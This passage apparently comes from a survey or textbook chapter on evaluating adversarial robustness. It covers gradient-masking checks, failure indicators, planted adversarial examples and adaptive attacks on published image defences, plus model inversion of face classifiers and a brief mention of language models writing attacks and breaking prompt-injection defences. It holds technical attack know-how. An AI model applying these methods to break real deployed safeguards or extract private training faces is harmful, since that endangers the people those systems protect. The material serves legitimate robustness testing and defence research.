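The comparison with random sampling takes the most computation. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. None of these points should be adversarial if a gradient attack failed on the same image. Carlini and colleagues recommend doing this for about a hundred images.

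If random perturbations find no adversarial examples, that is almost no evidence that a gradient attack worked. Suppose a linear model has weights of equal size on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the change in the margin has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, which is $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times smaller. Even if an image is so close to the boundary that an attacker needs only a tenth of the budget, a random perturbation has to land about 5.5 standard deviations from the average to cross it, and 100,000 attempts have about a 0.15% chance of doing so even once. Because random hits are so unlikely, finding one where the gradient attack found nothing is strong evidence that the attack failed.

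### The five checks on one defence

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, applied all five checks to their own defence, MAN. It adds a second network that looks at each image and estimates how to translate the label an attack has induced back into the true one. They trained both networks together on clean and PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, MAN scored 82.72% on clean images and gave these results at ℓ∞ 8/255, except where the table gives another budget:

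| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One step or 40 steps of PGD | 76.81% or 44.83% |
| PGD examples from another network or from MAN itself | 70.13% or 44.83% |
| PGD with no effective limit | 0% |
| 100,000 random points around each image that PGD failed to break | No adversarial examples |
| PGD at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66%, 8.12% |

MAN passed every check, but the first comparison, between the single-step and 40-step attacks, may have been too easy. If the single step had the same length as each of the 40 steps, 0.007, it used less than a quarter of the budget of 0.031, and almost any attack with more steps would have beaten it. (The paper prints the unlimited budget as "255/25", presumably a slip for 255/255, but both values let the attacker change any pixel to anything.)

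The results give no reason to suspect that PGD failed badly, and AutoAttack confirms this, since it lowered MAN's score only to 39.43%. The results don't show that MAN is better than ordinary adversarial training, which scored 39.01% under AutoAttack. The 0.42-point difference could easily be chance, because the standard deviations over repeated runs were 0.73 and 0.51 points. Under PGD, MAN led by 2.45 points. Zhou and colleagues give the improvements as 5.78% under PGD and 1.08% under AutoAttack, but these are relative gains, not percentage points.

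Zhou and colleagues' ℓ2 results are harder to trust. With a stated budget of 0.5, Carlini and Wagner's attack left MAN with 43.17% accuracy after 200 steps, while a model with ordinary adversarial training fell to 0.00%. Another ℓ2 attack, DDN, reduced MAN to 10.63% in 40 steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 32% of the test images, possibly because MAN outputs probabilities and the attack uses a loss designed for logits. Zhou and colleagues had run the five checks only with ℓ∞ attacks, mostly PGD, and those checks give no assurance about other attacks.

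### Measuring the loss surface

Besides doubling the number of attack steps, Carlini and colleagues suggest making two plots. The attack's success plotted against the number of steps should level off, and the loss on a single image, plotted over the course of the attack, should move mostly in the desired direction. If the loss jumps back and forth, a smaller step size may help. They mention one case that required a million gradient steps.

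A plot of the loss along the gradient can show why an attack fails. Gomes found that the loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, but rises much more slowly in a network that is robust without masking its gradients. If the loss rises sharply and then drops, the gradient is useful only very close to the image. The plot covers one direction out of thousands, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out problems in the others.

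Gomes also tried to reduce these patterns to numbers that would show how strongly a network masks its gradients. The gradient norm is the average length of the loss gradient. FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, and PGD collinearity is the average similarity between PGD's perturbations at consecutive steps. The linearisation error measures how far a straight-line prediction of the predicted class's logit, $\hat l$, is from its actual value $l$ at a perturbed image $x'$:

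$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat l(x') - l(x')|}{|l(x')|}\right].$$

These are some of the results at 8/255:

| Network | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| FGSM training after the collapse | 0.397 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |
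| Feature Scattering | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| PGD training | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 0.010 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

Gomes considers the two similarity measures the most useful. They separate the two defences with masked gradients, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, from the two networks in the last rows. The gradient norm barely distinguishes these two defences from PGD training. It is also ambiguous, because a very small gradient can be rounded to zero and a very large one can come from a loss surface that bends sharply.

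None of the four numbers can identify masking without an accuracy score. The undefended network's similarities are as low as the collapsed network's, even though PGD easily breaks the undefended network. Low similarity therefore suggests masking only in a network that also appears robust. Gomes warns that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. Gomes also validated the measures against the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, including AutoAttack. A network that resisted all of these attacks by masking its gradients would have looked sound in that validation.

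A confidence histogram needs only one pass through the network per image, and it should include only the correctly classified images. If the network gives most of them a probability of almost exactly 1, cross-entropy attacks may fail, so the obvious next test is an attack based on logit differences. Unusually low confidence is also a reason for doubt, as Naseer and colleagues showed in their label-smoothing experiment.

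### How a false score passes

The five comparisons can reveal a problem only if it affects the compared attacks differently. Networks trained on adv-KIP images scored nearly the same under one-step and iterative attacks, and slightly lower under the iterative ones, as expected. Yet they had almost no robustness against AutoAttack. The networks' overconfidence had weakened both the one-step and the iterative attacks, because these used the same loss.

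Naseer and colleagues report that Feature Scattering and a related defence, AvMixup, "generally pass the tests" but may still mask their gradients. Whether Feature Scattering passes depends on how strictly the tester reads the results. Its accuracy fell by six points when Gomes doubled the budget, which would satisfy a tester who checked only for a fall. Athalye and colleagues ask for a significantly higher attack success rate after a significant increase in the budget. By that standard, and compared with the 26-point fall for adversarial training with unlabelled images, Feature Scattering looks suspicious.

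Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, fails at least one. They also suggest testing the attack with parts of the defence switched off. For example, if a defence relies on random numbers, the tester can fix them at one value. If the attack still fails, it probably contains an error, since the supposed source of the robustness is gone.

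### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned part of this detective work into software. Their program watches a gradient attack as it runs and looks for six known kinds of failure:

| Failure | The indicator is triggered if | Suggested repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Approximate the component that blocks it |
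| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| Error in the code | The attack found an adversarial example but ended at a point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Increase the step size or the number of steps |
| Attack on the wrong model | The example fools a substitute but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
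| Search stuck at a bad point | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The second indicator compares the loss $L_0$ at the image with the losses $L_i$ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

$$V(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

For the fourth, they write the attack as minimising a loss and keep track of its lowest value so far, $\hat L^{(i)}$, at each step $i$. After $n$ steps, they compute

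$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}} .$$

Using the lowest value so far prevents a loss that jumps up and down from looking like progress.

The third failure had not been reported before. The PGD implementations in four popular Python libraries returned the last point they reached, even if an earlier point had already fooled the model. In tests of the k-winners-take-all defence, this discarded successful attacks on 23% of the images.

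Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, mostly ones whose original evaluations others had already shown to be wrong. They used 100 images for each and repaired the attacks as the indicators suggested. For comparison, they ran APGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, without adapting either to the defence:

| Defence | Original attack | Better of the two APGD attacks | Repaired attack |
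| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. PGD triggered none when run on an undefended network, which scored 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%. Two controls are too few to show how often the indicators give false alarms.

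APGD did as well as the repaired attack on several defences, but the better loss depended on the defence. Against the detector, APGD left 3% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 68% with the DLR loss. DLR also did badly against deep neural rejection, leaving 20% accuracy. That defence gives nearly equal scores to all classes when an image is unlike its training data, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes extremely small.

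After the repairs, two indicators were still triggered for k-winners-take-all, so its true robust accuracy may be below 9%. The last two repairs are also hard to automate, because someone has to understand how the defence works and choose a different loss.

Pintor and colleagues then applied the two APGD attacks to six more defences, most of them from RobustBench, at ℓ∞ 8/255. For every defence, the attacks without a budget failed on at least two of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion is too strong for five of the defences. When Gomes ran PGD without a budget on one of them, adversarial training with unlabelled images, accuracy fell to 0.0%. The failures may therefore come from APGD, whose first step is twice the budget. With an enormous budget, such a step can turn nearly every pixel fully dark or fully bright,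 so a failure there is little evidence of how the attack behaves at 8/255. Rebuffi and colleagues trained another of the six defences, and on RobustBench the best known attack barely improved on AutoAttack for their strongest network.

The sixth defence, by Stutz and colleagues, is more worrying. It scored 90%, and both attacks failed on all ten images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

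Existing tools give simpler warnings. AutoAttack alerts the user to randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench marks a result as potentially flawed if the gradient-free Square attack gives a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that Square is slow and can fail, so this warning will not catch every bad evaluation. Their own indicators cover only known failures of gradient attacks, so a stronger attack may still exist even if none is triggered.

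### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, evaluators usually can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak, because they don't know whether adversarial examples exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by changing the model so that adversarial examples do exist. If an attack can't find one in the changed model, its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness.

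The test keeps the layers that compute an image's features, $f^*$, and builds a new last layer, which turns the features into class scores, for each test image $x$:

1. Draw random points close to $x$, at distances below $\xi\varepsilon$ with $\xi<1$, and label them 0 along with $x$ itself.
2. Draw random points at distance exactly ε from $x$ and label them 1.
3. Train a linear layer $g$ to separate the two groups by their features, and skip the image if $g$ can't separate them perfectly.
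4. Run the original attack on the combined model $h = g\circ f^*$, starting from $x$.

Each point in the second group lies within the budget and gets a different label from $x$, so it is an adversarial example for $h$. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds any adversarial example, whether or not it is one of these points. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. The feature layers are unchanged, so anything in them that blocks a gradient remains. The researchers also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, since an attack may fail only when the logits are very large.

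Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. The original attacks on 11 of them failed. Two of the 11 had not been broken before, and they used the test to find the faults. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found a planted example for only 4% of the images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose from 0.04 to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

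The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which rejects suspicious images. An attack has to fool the classifier without being rejected, so the planted examples must be images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the test if the detector rejects few images in the new task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reversed test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that also imitated the features of a harmless image scored 0.99 and reduced the detector's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

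Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. This error has no effect in the test because the planted model classifies every starting image correctly, which makes the predicted and true labels the same. The other was the evaluation of Feature Scattering, a defence for which random sampling alone found a planted example more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder for this defence.

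The test's difficulty therefore matters a great deal. The tester can make it harder by adding points to the first group or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted examples, which leaves less room for others. Planting more examples makes it easier. For one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the original PGD attack, AutoPGD and FAB, which had left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% respectively. As they moved the boundary closer, the two weaker attacks found fewer planted examples, while FAB still found one every time.

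They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack under test scores almost perfectly. This gives the tester an incentive to stop at a version that any attack would pass. They therefore also run a random attack with about as many attempts as the real attack has queries, and the real attack passes only if it does much better.

Four attacks failed the test even though they had already broken their defences, so a low score means only that a stronger attack may exist. A high score is also limited evidence, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones, even in the harder versions of the test. The planted examples come from random points at the edge of the budget, whereas random sampling almost never finds natural ones.

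The test also has practical limits. A defence without a linear last layer needs its own version of the test, and Zimmermann and colleagues think making one may be impossible for some classifiers based on generative models. The planted model has only two classes, too few for AutoAttack's DLR losses. And because all 13 defences were much weaker than claimed, the experiment doesn't show how often the test would reject the original evaluation of a robust defence.

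## When is a standard set of attacks not enough?

AutoAttack's four attacks and their settings are public, so anyone designing a defence can find out in advance what it will do. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states the consequence as an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust.

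Developers often try many versions of a defence and publish the one with the best score. Even if they don't intend to cheat, this favours versions on which the attacks happen to work badly. Suppose 20 versions are equally robust, but their AutoAttack scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point because AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples on some versions than on others. The best of the 20 will score, on average, about 1.9 points above the mean.

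Testers can't apply AutoAttack directly to a detector, because it looks for images that the model misclassifies, and the detector may reject those images. AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses in ordinary classifiers. It had been tested on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and it only partially broke two that their own attacks broke completely. The adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, for example, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under their attack, which estimated the slope of the loss over a region around the image. Their attack used 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. That is more than 200 times the computation of AutoAttack, which explains part of the gap.

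### How to design an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented all of them. Every defence was weaker than its designers had claimed, though the attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero.

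"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports that almost all of the 13 defences it examines came with an adaptive evaluation, although it also says that three had none. Many of the others reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it enough. ME-Net, for instance, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its original evaluation used an approximate gradient to get past the reconstruction but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging 40 gradients at each step lowered accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%.

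The first task is to find the component the defence depends on. One of the 13 defences was a generative classifier with three networks, whose score for each class combined four terms. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The attacker then needs a loss that measures success. A loss is "consistent", in their terminology, if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Another of the defences had one detector per class, each giving a score $h_i(x)$. It predicted the class with the highest score and rejected the image if that score was too low. Its designers attacked it by maximising

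$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x').$$

Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 1. If the attack raises both by 4, the loss rises from 1 to 5, but the prediction stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class $t$ and maximised

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x'),$$

which is positive exactly when class $t$ wins. After that point the attack only raised $h_t$, so that the defence would accept the image. They repeated this for every wrong class, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. They had expected this defence to hold, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

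The attack should be as simple as possible, so that a failure is easier to diagnose. One detector rejected an image if random noise changed the model's prediction too much, or if the image was too far from the decision boundary. Its designers had attacked it with a four-term loss meant to fool the classifier and pass both checks at once. Tramèr and colleagues first ran plain PGD to get a confident misclassification, then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

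### Error-correcting codes

A defence by Verma and Swami gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The classifier then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output, so an attacker should have to fool several networks at once. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

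Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the model also kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier should score above 10%. The designers had cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. The sigmoid alone can block the gradient. When the network's output is large, the sigmoid's value rounds to exactly 1, as an overconfident model's probability does, and its computed slope is then 0.

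Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attack and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits. This reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts each, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. Accuracy fell to below 5%. These techniques were all well known already, and the method was the same however many networks the defence used.

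### A front end that hides the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues could find the fault in the error-correcting code by reading the program. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a model with no such visible fault. The model has a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds its input directly to its output and usually helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and adversarially trained the denoiser at a tiny learning rate for at most one epoch.

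They then tested single models and random ensembles. An ensemble contains three models and picks one at random each time it receives an image. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. "Estimated slopes" means PGD with gradients estimated from the model's outputs, and "approximate gradient" means PGD with gradients that ignore the front end.

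| Model | Clean | PGD | Square | Estimated slopes | Approximate gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Three networks with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end protects against PGD but not Square, while random choice protects against Square but not PGD. Together they resist both attacks, but the last column shows that the model has almost no robustness. The approximate gradient works because the front end barely changes the image.

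Square fails on the ensembles because it compares the scores of an image before and after a change, but the same network scores both versions only one time in three. Otherwise, the difference between two networks can hide the effect of the change. An attacker could counter this by averaging many queries for each image, as Croce and Hein did with Square against randomised models, but that takes much more computation. AutoAttack's version for randomised models omits Square, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it.

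Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without front ends. With networks trained at 2/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 64% under plain PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, about the same as the average accuracy when PGD attacked each network separately.

The scores became more misleading when the frozen classifier had itself been through adversarial training. Here the adaptive attack computed perturbations on the classifier without its front end and applied them to the complete model:

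| Classifier's training budget | One network, AutoAttack | One network, adaptive | Three networks, AutoAttack with Square | Three networks, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranks the ensembles in reverse order, so the least robust model appears to be the best. Its score of 90.8% is far above the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, which excludes randomised models. The single network trained at 8/255 scored 60.8%, which would be unremarkable for a good adversarially trained network. However, the gradient attacks had left its accuracy at 82.6%, and Square then broke more than a fifth of all the images, which is a warning sign. In the corresponding ensemble, this sign is almost absent because Square lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

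Boytsov and colleagues attribute the results to gradient masking. They looked for numerical faults and found none. Accuracy stayed above zero even when they let the attacker change every pixel without limit, which is another sign of masking. They don't explain how the training produces the masking. It probably arises because a front end can lower its adversarial training loss by weakening PGD, the same shortcut that appears in one-step adversarial training. The recipe worked every time, on three datasets and with several types of classifier, so a developer could easily produce such a model by accident.

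### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Their no-free-lunch argument applies to a fixed attack, however, not to a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write such attacks, using 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written for a course. The language model received the code and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

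The best model on the published code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but far fewer of the real defences (the paper's counts range from six to nine). The researchers divided the task into four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed them for these numbers of defences:

| Step | Defences out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
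| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

Most of the failures were programming problems. No language model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't contain. The failures at the last step matter more for adaptive attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet automated the routine part of the work, but it never found the right repair when a defence had gradients that pointed in a useless direction.

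The threshold for success depends little on the claims made for each defence. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so an attack only slightly better than AutoAttack would count as breaking it, whereas an attack that cut an inflated score from 80% to 50% would probably not count.

These results date from March 2025, and newer models probably score higher. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that language-model agents had designed attacks on other language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. But the agents did much worse without access to the earlier methods, so they were building on attacks that people had invented. Defences for language models have otherwise followed the same pattern as those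 for images. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports breaking all eight defences it examined, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that expert humans still succeed where automated attacks fail.

### Leakage of training data

Fixed attacks can mislead privacy tests too. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model, such as a face classifier, to reconstruct recognisable images of the people in its training data. The attacker uses an image generator to search for a face that the model classifies as the target person. A second classifier, the evaluator, then checks whether the face is recognisable as that person. A failed search counts in the defence's favour, as a failed attack does in a robustness test.

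In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reported what happened when Smith, Torp and Breuer changed the standard attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. For one variant, they used cross-entropy with altered target probabilities. The target person gets slightly more than 1 and everyone else slightly less than 0:

$$q_c = 1.05 - \frac{0.05}{C}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c - q_c,$$

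where $C$ is the number of people, $o_c$ is the target person's logit and $p_c$ is the probability the model gives that person. With ordinary cross-entropy, $q_c = 1$ and the gradient vanishes as $p_c$ approaches 1. With the altered target, it stays at about −0.05, so an overconfident model cannot stop the search.

These are some of their results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs. Each figure is the share of reconstructions that the evaluator recognised as the right person:

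| Target model | Standard attack | Best adapted attack | Standard attack, adversarially trained evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

Across the defences and ordinary training methods on FaceScrub, measured leakage was 1.16 to 6.59 times as high under the adapted attack as under the standard one. The largest increase was for negative label smoothing, a defence that deliberately makes the model overconfident. On CelebA, another set of faces, leakage from the same defence rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the data. According to the study, Trap-MID leaks more under the adapted attack than an undefended model does under the standard one. But when both face the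 adapted attack, which is the fairer comparison, Trap-MID still reduces leakage by about 10 points.

Measured leakage depended on the evaluator. On the same reconstructions, the adversarially trained evaluator recognised twice as many faces as the standard one did from the adversarially trained model, but little more than half as many from the undefended model. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth, but they conclude that the standard evaluator understates leakage from models that rely on robust features. That is plausible, but an evaluator trained like the target model may also respond to patterns that a person would not recognise. Human judgements of the reconstructed faces would help to settle whether it does.

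The weak tests had also obscured a relationship between leakage and accuracy across models. Smith and colleagues used 16 models to fit a formula that predicts leakage from clean and robust accuracy, then applied it to 32 others. Its root-mean-square error was 28 points with the standard attack and evaluator, and 16 points after they changed both. However, they measured robust accuracy with unmodified AutoAttack, so the value used in the formula may be wrong for any model with masked gradients.

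### Certified lower bounds

However well designed, an attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof. One kind of proof limits how fast the network's output can change. Let $m(x)$ be the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, and suppose that for all pairs of images

$$|m(x') - m(x)| \le K\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

If $m(x) > K\varepsilon$, no change within the budget can reduce the margin to zero, so the prediction is certified. With $K = 10$ and a margin of 3, the prediction is certified at ε = 0.25, because the margin can fall by at most 2.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound allows a fall of 5, so the proof fails. The image may still be robust, because $K$ describes the steepest change anywhere and the margin may fall much more slowly near this image.

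A tester with both a proof and an attack can sort the correctly classified images into those the proof certifies, those the attack breaks and those left undecided. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, the proof certifies 45 and the attack breaks 30. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because 15 images are undecided. A better attack or proof can only narrow this range, by breaking or certifying some of the undecided images.

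The front-end ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, but the adaptive attack shows that its robust accuracy on the test sample is at most 18.2%. Without a proof of robustness, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 18.2%.

A certificate covers every attack within its norm and budget, including attacks not yet invented. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists attacks on certified defences, such as the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues. But a correct proof holds within its limits, so these attacks must go outside them or exploit an error in the implementation. The more common problem is that useful proofs are hard to obtain for large models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks relevant to deployed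 systems that process images and text.

### Does the result depend on the attacker's skill?

Proofs are rarely available, so most results depend on how good the attacker is. This is a serious objection to treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness. According to Smith and colleagues, the developers of negative label smoothing had tested their defence against a different loss and against a higher learning rate, but never against both together. Combining the two increased leakage several-fold. Developers who attack their own defence also have little incentive to keep trying once an attack fails.

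The objection is much weaker when an attack succeeds, because checking an adversarial example takes no skill. Tramèr and colleagues offered their adversarial examples to the developers of all 13 defences, and 12 groups replied and confirmed the results. A fixed suite also depends on skill, because it relies on what its authors knew when they wrote it.

The better argument for a fixed suite of attacks is that it makes results comparable, because nobody can make a rival's defence look worse by attacking it harder. But the comparison is fair only if the suite overestimates the robustness of every defence by about the same amount, and it overestimated that of the front-end ensemble with the 90.8% score by at least 72.6 percentage points.

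Testers can keep much of the benefit of both approaches by running the standard suite on every defence, adding adaptive attacks and combining the results image by image. Tramèr and colleagues would put the adaptive results in the main text and the standard ones in an appendix. They also describe the attacks that didn't work, which lets readers judge how hard they tried to break each defence.

A defence that attracts more attackers will still tend to get a lower score than an equally robust one that nobody has examined. An automated agent with a fixed budget could reduce this problem by spending the same effort on every defence. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so running one on every new defence would be affordable. But if one agent became the standard, developers could again select the versions of a defence that it happened not to break.
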